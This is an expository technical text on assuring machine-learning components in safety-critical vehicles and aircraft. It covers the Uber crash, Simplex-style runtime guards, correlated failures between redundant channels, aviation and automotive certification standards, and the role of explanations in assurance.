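Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. With only one position to work from, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assigned the object a goal typical of its kind, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

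The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within those limits. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

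The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the woman at around 50 km/h, because with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ the brakes take more than a second to reach full force. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at around 35 km/h, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear.

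Perception of this kind is normally the learned part of a self-driving car, so the changing labels are the most likely contribution of machine learning to the crash. People had chosen everything else: discarding the history, the goals, the omission of jaywalkers, the one-second delay and the braking limits. An object's past positions do not depend on its type, and a reviewer who asked what would happen if the labels kept changing could have found the flaw in discarding the history without examining the model's weights. Nolte and colleagues argue for separating risks that come from an open, unpredictable road from those specific to learned algorithms. Leaving out jaywalkers is a risk of the first kind, because it would have impaired a hand-written classifier too.

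Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It then replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that the car would have labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tracking fix.

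The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, with Uber's poor safety management contributing. The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency brake, which was off because Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not prioritize between braking commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, its brake would have slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the predicted benefit is large.

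### How a guard works

Volvo's brake is an example of a guard, a separate mechanism that can override another component while the car is running. The standard pattern for a guard is Simplex, which pairs a capable controller whose safety can't be assured with a simple, safe one, and adds a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally devised Simplex to try out complex new controllers safely on critical systems.

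1. The learned component proposes an action, such as keeping the present speed.
2. A checker calculates whether the simple fallback could still keep the car safe after that action.
3. If it could, the switch lets the action through.
4. If it could not, the switch hands control to the fallback, which brakes.
5. Control goes back to the learned component when the danger has passed.

The fallback does not need to be able to drive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can drive, but it is allowed to control the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

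The checker has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A car at 70 km/h that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second, the car may travel another two metres before it reacts, so the switch to the fallback must happen with at least 27 metres left. On a wet road, where engineers might be able to count on only 5 m/s², the switch must happen with about 40 metres left, so the checker will intervene more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes more generally that the learned controller's freedom depends on the range of conditions from which engineers can certify that the fallback will recover. It proposes choosing among several fallbacks as conditions change.

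### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

What Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective minimises trust in learned components and bases the safety claim on guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can assure in the usual way. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. Real designs lie somewhere between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the learned component. Engineers have long used a similar approach when they put off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality into critical systems.

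Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end because they think the understanding needed to assure learned components directly cannot currently be attained. They acknowledge, however, that guards have drawbacks. A simple emergency brake deals with forward collisions, but one study of American crashes sorted them into 37 categories. The brake also does not prevent a robotaxi from blocking an ambulance. A guard with better perception could detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly, but better perception usually requires a learned component.

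Both perspectives face the same difficulty, which is that a conventional guard may depend on information that only a learned component can supply. If an unmanned aircraft has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. But a car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the detector it is guarding, it will miss anyone the detector misses, however carefully engineers have verified the guard's calculations. If it uses a learned detector of its own, that detector also needs assurance. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need sophisticated perception.

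### A guard that sees without learning

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reduce the problem by requiring less of the guard. To avoid hitting something, a car does not need to know what it is. Their guard uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm that separates points on the ground from points on anything that stands on it. They derive a rule that the algorithm will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

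y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. No comparable rule exists for a neural network.

The rule leads to a speed limit. Let R be the greatest distance at which the guard is sure to detect an obstacle of a given height, D a small safety gap, L the system's delay and A the car's braking. At speed v, the car can always stop in time for a stationary obstacle if

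vL + v²/(2A) ≤ R − D.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the speed limit in the simulation was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies an R of about 21 metres. SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h would slightly exceed that limit.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded on real roads, containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted the detections of 7,402 obstacles, and the researchers examined the other 163 cases by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and found that in the remaining ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into pieces, so they counted no misses. This is good evidence that the algorithm detects obstacles in clear weather, but it is weaker than 7,565 independent tests would be, because the same object appears in many successive frames and the guard's designers judged the doubtful cases.

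The guard brakes when it detects an obstacle in the car's way that the main system has not reported. Once the main system reports the obstacle, the guard releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be safer than the alternatives, and the guard cannot determine whether it is. They also cite the Uber crash as one of the fatal collisions that motivate their work. But Uber's system had an object on its list for 5.6 seconds and predicted the wrong path for it, so a guard that acts only on missing objects might not have braked. Volvo's emergency brake determined whether a collision was coming without relying on what Uber's system had detected.

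### What false alarms and switching cost

A guard can prevent a crash, but it can also stop the car needlessly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a driving simulator by making the learned system miss an obstacle, either in the car's lane or just beside it. The paper compared the guard from *Perception Simplex* with a new one that also uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The new guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

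| | No guard | Older guard | Newer guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle beside lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Obstacle beside lane: average time, completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The older guard made a needless emergency stop in nine runs out of ten, and the newer guard did so in three out of ten. The researchers put the obstacle where it was likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. There was no other traffic, the weather was clear and the obstacles never moved. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, so the safety claim rests mainly on a mathematical proof, which covers stationary obstacles and working sensors.

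Even a very low rate of false alarms matters on the road because the guard checks so often. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At one false alarm per million checks, it causes a needless emergency stop every 28 hours of driving, or about once a month for someone who drives an hour a day. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes, but each extra check delays the response to a real hazard, and Uber's one-second delay was an extreme version of that compromise.

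Switching can itself create hazards. For example, a car that stops without warning may be hit from behind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* notes that safety filters, which correct a controller's commands instead of replacing it, can cause chattering, where the commands jump rapidly back and forth. A switch with a single threshold can do the same if the car stays close to it, so designers usually require a wider margin for handing control back than for taking it away. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main system must also plan to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the guard. If two systems can both brake, a rule must set which one takes priority. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and worked out priorities with Volvo that depend on the circumstances, which added logic that engineers had to check.

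The newer guard has a further problem because it relies on lane estimates. Bansal and colleagues prove that it still protects against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They forbid the guard to use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, since a single fault could then disable both the guard and the detector. But in their experiment, the same learned model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors. Low sun could spoil both outputs at once, even though neither feeds into the other. The proof does not cover that case because it assumes that lane detection is correct.

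### Two channels are rarely as good as they look

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when someone is in the way. The car brakes if either channel detects the person. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, meaning that the other channel fails at the same time. The chance of a joint failure is

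0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. A third channel with the same shared failures would leave the figure almost unchanged. To get within a factor of two of one in a million, the two channels could share no more than about one failure in 1,000.

This can happen even when the channels share no parts. Suppose 1% of demands occur in thick fog, and each channel misses one in ten people in the fog but never misses anyone in clear air. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their misses in the fog are independent, both miss the person in 1% of foggy demands, which is again one in 10,000 demands overall. Some cases are hard for everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a human driver in San Francisco who hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. They doubt that any test set would have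 included such an event.

Testing can reveal a strong overlap but can't rule out a weak one. If joint failures occurred once in 10,000 demands, a few tens of thousands of labelled encounters would probably expose the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million demands without a joint failure.

The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently used conventional software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran it in 1986, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more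 often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the result to shared interpretations of ambiguous requirements, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About two thirds of the groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one input in the million,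 a several hundredfold reduction rather than the threefold one observed.

Buying from different suppliers does not solve the problem either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining programs from different AI models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would predict. It warns that suppliers train on overlapping data and build on common base models, so engineers should measure the correlation initially and after every update. The study's result is for AI-written programs, and pedestrian detectors may share more failures or fewer. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines correlated errors in learned models more generally, but its conclusions cover only the data sets and models it tested, and it derives no bound that an assessor could apply elsewhere. Jordan's retrained image classifiers also shared errors on some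 pictures, so a second network of the same kind may help little with hard cases.

### Where diversity does help

A second channel, even one that is only somewhat independent, can make a crude guard tolerable by reducing how often it has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system is there to make shutdowns rare, so it does not have to be reliable enough to guarantee safety. In a car, the main system might recognise a cardboard box ahead and be prepared to drive over it, while the emergency brake, detecting only an unidentified obstacle, would stop the car hard. A separate learned safety system that also detected an unidentified obstacle could change lanes in good time, and if it failed,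 the result would be an unpleasant stop for the passengers.

For the assured guard itself, there is a sounder multiplication than the one for two fallible channels. Bloomfield and Rushby note that very strong claims are possible if a guard is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose the learned detector fails once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor is 99% confident, on separate grounds, that the guard is free of faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the detector does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

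0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Fog does not spoil this calculation in the way it spoils the earlier one, because a guard without faults does its specified job on the hard demands as well as the easy ones.

However, the specified job may be narrow. The guarantee for the lidar guard in *Perception Simplex* covers obstacles that are tall enough and either stand still or move away, and it holds only at speeds up to the limit and when the lidar works properly. It doesn't cover someone who walks into the road in thick fog.

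## What certification rules ask for

A manufacturer gets a safety-critical product accepted by producing the evidence that published rules require. For aircraft software, the main rulebook is DO-178C, which the American and European aviation authorities accept. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Both standards require more work where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C has five levels, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety).

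Both also assume that people wrote the code to meet requirements that engineers can trace and test. Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests of the brake controller never reach one branch, either the engineers forgot a test, nobody wrote down the requirement behind that branch, or the branch does something that nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore one of the main ways to find unintended functions in conventional code.

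### Full coverage of the code, none of the weights

The pedestrian detector consists of an inference engine, which is ordinary code, and a file of 7.5 million weights that it reads as data. For each unit of the network, the engine multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The only decision in that code is whether the total is negative.

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 2 and −3, and its code sets negative totals to 0. Inputs of 1 and 0 give a total of 2, and inputs of 0 and 1 give −3, which becomes 0. These two tests exercise both outcomes of the decision, so coverage is 100%. If someone changes the weights to −2 and 3, the same tests give totals of −2 and 3, and coverage is still 100%, although the unit now responds to the other input.

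In the real network, one picture sends thousands of totals, some positive and some negative, through the same few lines of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give full coverage. It would do so even if the weights were random. Full coverage shows that the engine has no unused code, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether the detector finds people.

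A developer could instead generate code with a separate branch for every unit, so that full coverage requires tests that turn each unit both on and off. Two well-chosen inputs might be enough for a layer of 20 units, but the layer has over a million combinations of on and off units, and the detector's output depends on the combination.

### Evidence about data and training

EASA requires evidence about the learning process as well as the code. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements on new data.

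Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from the requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model, forming a W. For the braking system, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Engineers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the detector and on its data.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and keep the final test data separate.
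3. They train the model and freeze its weights.
4. They test the frozen model on the separate data.
5. They convert the model into a program for the car's chip and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the program in the complete system, against the requirements they started from.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training tools. A developer who wants credit for a training process that reliably produces safe models must qualify the tools separately. Otherwise, the evidence must come from the frozen model. If the chip or software that runs the model changes, the developer must analyze which evidence still holds, because the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically.

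EASA also wants a number for how well the model will do on new data. In the simplest case, a detector misses a share m of n pedestrians, chosen independently and at random from the conditions of use. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most

m + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 1,000 pedestrians, the added term is 3.9 percentage points, so SMIRK's detector could miss at most 3.1% of them for the test to show that it meets its 7% limit. With 10,000, the term falls to 1.2 points and the detector could miss up to 5.7%. The bound holds only for the tested weights and for conditions like those in the test.

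Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's AI programme manager as saying that it will initially accept no learned parts at levels A or B. It also accepts only supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service, and applicants can't claim a lower level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system. In aviation, a part whose failure could kill even a few people on board belongs at level B or above, so a learned detector with as much responsibility in an aircraft as SMIRK's has in its simulated car would probably be ineligible.

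### From European guidance to European law

EASA published these ideas as concept papers, which are not binding. Issue 02, from March 2024, contains what EASA calls a first set of usable objectives. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. Proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers "advanced automation", where the person using the system may be far away or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

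Binding rules are less developed. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA, it responds to the EU AI Act, the general European law on AI. The specifications are generic and do not yet connect to existing rules for areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would make that connection in 2026, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency describing the same plan. EASA's (2026) summary of its work for a September 2026 conference lists NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but no second proposal. In the meantime, the agency sets special conditions for each project.

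The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems start later. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so manufacturers have to check which dates are in force. The high-risk duties apply to aircraft and car brakes only indirectly, because the Act requires lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write future aviation and vehicle rules. This is why EASA is drafting its own rules for AI in aviation.

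### One project at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. It uses a document called an issue paper to agree with each applicant on what evidence is needed, and it plans to generalise from these cases once it has more experience. Its first approvals are for models whose weights stay fixed in service.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements:

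- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data
- what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. EASA also tests the final program, so the two authorities' approaches differ mainly in emphasis, but that difference affects what they think of a shared standard.

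The most critical learned function in aviation with a documented agreement on how to show compliance is a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is rated level D, which means a failure would have only minor effects. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, proposed the network and gave the FAA a description of it and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards.

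The conditions were strict for such a small function. The network only advises a pilot, who always makes the decision. It also had to meet the full requirements of its level, with no allowance for being part of a larger piece of software. The issue paper settles how Collins can show that its equipment complies, but it does not approve the equipment. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who describe the case, works for Collins. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, but they do not name any.

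The comparison holds only within aviation. Carmakers already sell emergency brakes with learned detectors, under approval schemes that do not use aviation's levels.

### A shared standard that stops at level C

American and European authorities can recognise each other's software approvals partly because both accept DO-178C. Without an equivalent for learned components, a manufacturer may have to do the certification work twice, once for each authority. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on the problem since 2019. Its draft standard is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

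Its central idea is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models grouped with the data processing they need and assured as a single item. In the braking system, that would include the code that resizes each picture, the network, and the code that removes duplicate boxes. Existing standards still apply to the code and the hardware. The grouping matters because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, engineers can check whether the program still behaves like the trained model only after the pieces are assembled.

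According to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of the standard covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C. Developers can't use it if a hazard analysis gives the function a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish the document in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning should follow by the middle of 2027.

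The models the standard covers have fixed weights and can give bit-identical results under fixed conditions. The same page is therefore wrong about these models when it describes AI systems, unlike other avionics software, as "fundamentally non-deterministic". Bezzecchi and colleagues more accurately write that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but their claim that similar inputs get consistent responses is too strong, because changing a few pixels can change the label.

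### Arguments in place of detailed requirements

The car industry's main text on AI safety is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 and a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function isn't good enough, as when a detector works as designed but misses someone in fog.

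ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, with material on data, testing, tools and monitoring in use. It does not list tests that make a detector safe. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or the process. Hazard analysis is also outside its scope. The approach is sensible but incomplete, because it leaves the manufacturer to make the link between vehicle safety and model performance that Nolte and colleagues found missing.

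AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more detailed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the assurance case. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for SMIRK.

The worked example is a detector for stop signs. It must detect and correctly locate a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit allows almost 18 false signs a minute. The design can be safe only if the code that receives the detections waits for several frames before it stops the car and the false signs don't persist from one frame to the next.

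The engineers then translate these limits into a required mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, and it can be high even when the result on one of these is bad. Paterson and colleagues therefore require a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original limits. Testing the three limits directly as well would be simpler in practice.

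AMLAS has four criteria for data. Relevance means that the data match the place of use, so the data for a car used in Britain need British road signs, and engineers have to remove foreign signs from photographs taken in Germany. Completeness means that the data include every feasible combination of conditions such as rain, fog and glare. Accuracy means that labels and measurements are correct, and balance means that there are enough examples of each kind of object. A separate team holds back the verification data, which should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases.

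AMLAS also acknowledges that repeated training produces different models. In the example, several candidates meet the safety requirements, and the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. That choice is reasonable, but it uses only the two error rates already measured. Any difference in how the candidates perform in fog will show up only if the later verification tests include enough fog.

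### Sorting components by what engineers can show

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to any industry. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it, and offers a way to sort AI components by how far those standards can still help.

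| Class | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| I | Develop and review the component under existing safety standards |
| II | Use existing standards in part and fill the gaps with further methods |
| III | Neither; no known methods reduce the risk enough |

Different parts of one component can fall into different classes. The libraries that run a neural network (the detector's engine) can be Class I, while the trained model (the detector's weights) is more likely to be Class II or III. A separate scale describes how the system uses the component. The pedestrian detector would be at the most demanding usage level, because its output can lead to automatic braking.

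The scheme is clear, but it does not resolve the difficult cases. To choose between Class II and Class III for the detector, its engineers need to know whether they can find methods that reduce the risk enough, which is what they were trying to find out.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises the document's picture of an AI system, in which a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is much like ordinary software, so existing standards can often cover it. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 using a neural network that helped to set the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. Unlike a neutral software library, such a controller contains learned parts, embodies the goals of the application and can cause an accident by giving a wrong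 command.

The criticism is sound for learned controllers but weaker for the pedestrian detector, where the weights are the model and the inference engine is the algorithm. Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", though not "algorithm".

TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, although Ladkin warns that courts may still read such documents as the profession's view of good practice. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes the first part of a planned successor, TS 22440, as a set of requirements. Another part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives application examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

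### Planned changes to an approved model

Retraining produces a new component, so under most rules the manufacturer has to go back to the assessor. Since December 2022, American medical-device law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

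Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a predetermined change control plan for a medical device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

If a company expects to retrain its eye-disease grader for a new type of camera, the protocol could specify how many photographs from that camera the company will collect and what share of the patients who need referral the new model must catch. The share caught varied widely with the random seed among the graders that Boumeshed and colleagues trained, yet any of them could have passed under a protocol that set a minimum only for accuracy on the old cameras.

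To keep a model from passing by luck, a good protocol can also limit how many times the company may retrain and retest it, and require fresh test data for each attempt. The plan's value depends on tests that someone must specify before seeing the new model.

No plan can anticipate every problem. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose users found, after deployment, that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This was a new hazard, so the hazard analysis needed to be revisited, and retraining the tool under an old protocol would not have done that.

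### Where the texts are silent

The table compares three approaches on the causes of problems that earlier tests exposed. The entries for the two aviation authorities follow Bezzecchi and colleagues' account and the list of challenges in Issue 02 of the concept paper. "Silent" means these texts state no requirement on the point.

| | EASA's learning assurance | FAA's six characteristics | AMLAS |
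|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and data | Suitable performance measures; complete, accurate and correctly labelled data | Requirements on error and precision; data for all valid inputs | Safety limits turned into model requirements; relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data |
| Underspecification | Lists the related problem of model variance as a challenge | Silent | Expects several different models to pass; developers choose by error trade-off |
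| Identical outputs on repeated runs | Fixed model under version control; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent |
| Target hardware and software | Evidence that conversion does no harm; new analysis after a change | Evidence from the deployed system | Recorded assumptions; repeated verification on the target hardware |

All three deal with the target hardware. In the AMLAS example, the car needs a lighter software library that stores the weights in fewer bits, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on the car's computer.

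Underspecification gets much less attention. Model variance is how much a model changes with its training data, not with its random seed. None of the three approaches, as described, requires developers to retrain several times and compare the results on stress tests. This comparison is more useful when developers retrain often or can't list every dangerous condition than when they ship a single set of weights and test it thoroughly in all of those conditions.

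The omission of repeatability matters less for this detector's braking than for an assessor who wants to replay an incident exactly. ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 are much longer, and their tables of contents have no heading for underspecification or repeatable outputs, though the text may still cover either topic.

### Does a good process limit the failure rate?

The FAA thinks ARP6983/ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the program they deploy. Its concern is that a developer can follow every step of a process and still produce a detector that misses too many people.

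Conventional software is open to the same objection. DO-178C requires more work at level A than at level D, but it doesn't require measuring a failure rate, and testing could not show that the rate is low enough for airliners. Authorities accept the process because software developed this way has a long and good service record. Learning assurance has no such record yet, so the same amount of paperwork justifies less confidence.

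*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues against using failure rates for AI at all, because software failures are systematic and a rate does little to identify which design mistake to fix. This is a good reason not to treat a neural network like a valve with a known lifetime, but misses are still worth counting because the inputs vary unpredictably.

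A detector is in one respect easier to measure than the brake controller, because its requirement is already a rate. A test on ten thousand suitable labelled pedestrians can show whether it misses more than 7% of pedestrians. Process evidence supports that result by showing that the labels are right, that the test data were separate from the training data and that the sample resembles the roads where the car will drive. The FAA is therefore right to insist on evidence from the deployed program, and such evidence can be enough where modest rates are acceptable. Neither this evidence nor process evidence can support a claim of one failure in 10⁹ hours for a learned component, so limiting the first edition of the standard to levels C and D makes sense.

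Measured performance still isn't the same as safety. The committee's slides call the two synonymous for machine learning once developers have set thresholds and decided which errors to accept, but Paterson and colleagues disagree because safety depends on the rest of the system, its surroundings and its hazards. The braking example supports their view, since scattered misses do less harm than the same number in a row.

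### Is the difference from conventional software overstated?

Nolte and colleagues think that standards distinguish too sharply between AI and other software. Nobody can list every situation a self-driving car will meet, whether its software is learned or hand-written. Both kinds of software need a careful analysis of the roads, monitoring in service and a way to take the fleet off the road if something goes wrong. Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model of development. Nolte and colleagues reply that much of the problem comes from the open road.

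They also show how hard it is to define AI. The AI Act's definition could include any sufficiently complex program that follows fixed rules. ISO/PAS 8800's narrower definition requires that human knowledge does not completely define the model. They prefer this definition because it identifies an actual difference between AI and conventional software.

Collins has made a more practical version of the argument. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker who describes the company's application says that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The FAA wants to use existing methods wherever they work, but its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

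The objection is right about requirements, as Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers showed, but it is weaker about checking the component against those requirements. Nolte and colleagues themselves accept that three problems are specific to AI: the opacity of a network, its sensitivity to small changes, and the question of whether its data are sufficient.

Checking behaviour is enough for Collins's function because engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the conventional algorithm it replaces. That algorithm needs far more computation, but engineers can run it on the ground for as many combinations of weight, weather and altitude as they like. No conventional algorithm gives the right answer for every picture of a street, so each test of the pedestrian detector needs either a person to label the picture or a simulator that generates the picture with its labels.

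## What explanations contribute to assurance

An explanation of a learned component describes why it gave a particular output or how it works in general. For the pedestrian detector, it might be a heat map colouring the pixels that raised the score most. Regulators ask for explanations alongside test results, but what explanations add to an assurance case depends on who needs them and how far anyone can trust them.

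### Four users

Developers want to find faults before release. If the detector relies on crosswalk stripes, they need to know so that they can change the training images. A certifier needs correct evidence for a claim about the finished system. An operator, such as a pilot or driver, has to decide within seconds whether to trust an output. An accident investigator wants to know what caused one past output, and needs the recorded image and the exact software that processed it to find out.

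EASA's 2024 concept paper similarly separates end users from engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. It also distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output, which can be simpler and so suit people who are not machine-learning specialists.

An operator may need an explanation that corrects a specific mistaken belief, as in the 1989 Kegworth air crash in England. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737-400 and smoke filled the cabin. In the older 737s the pilots knew, smoke in the cabin would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left. The left engine then failed and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI co-pilot would have to work out what the pilots wrongly believed and direct their attention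 to the instruments that contradicted it, rather than only describe its own workings.

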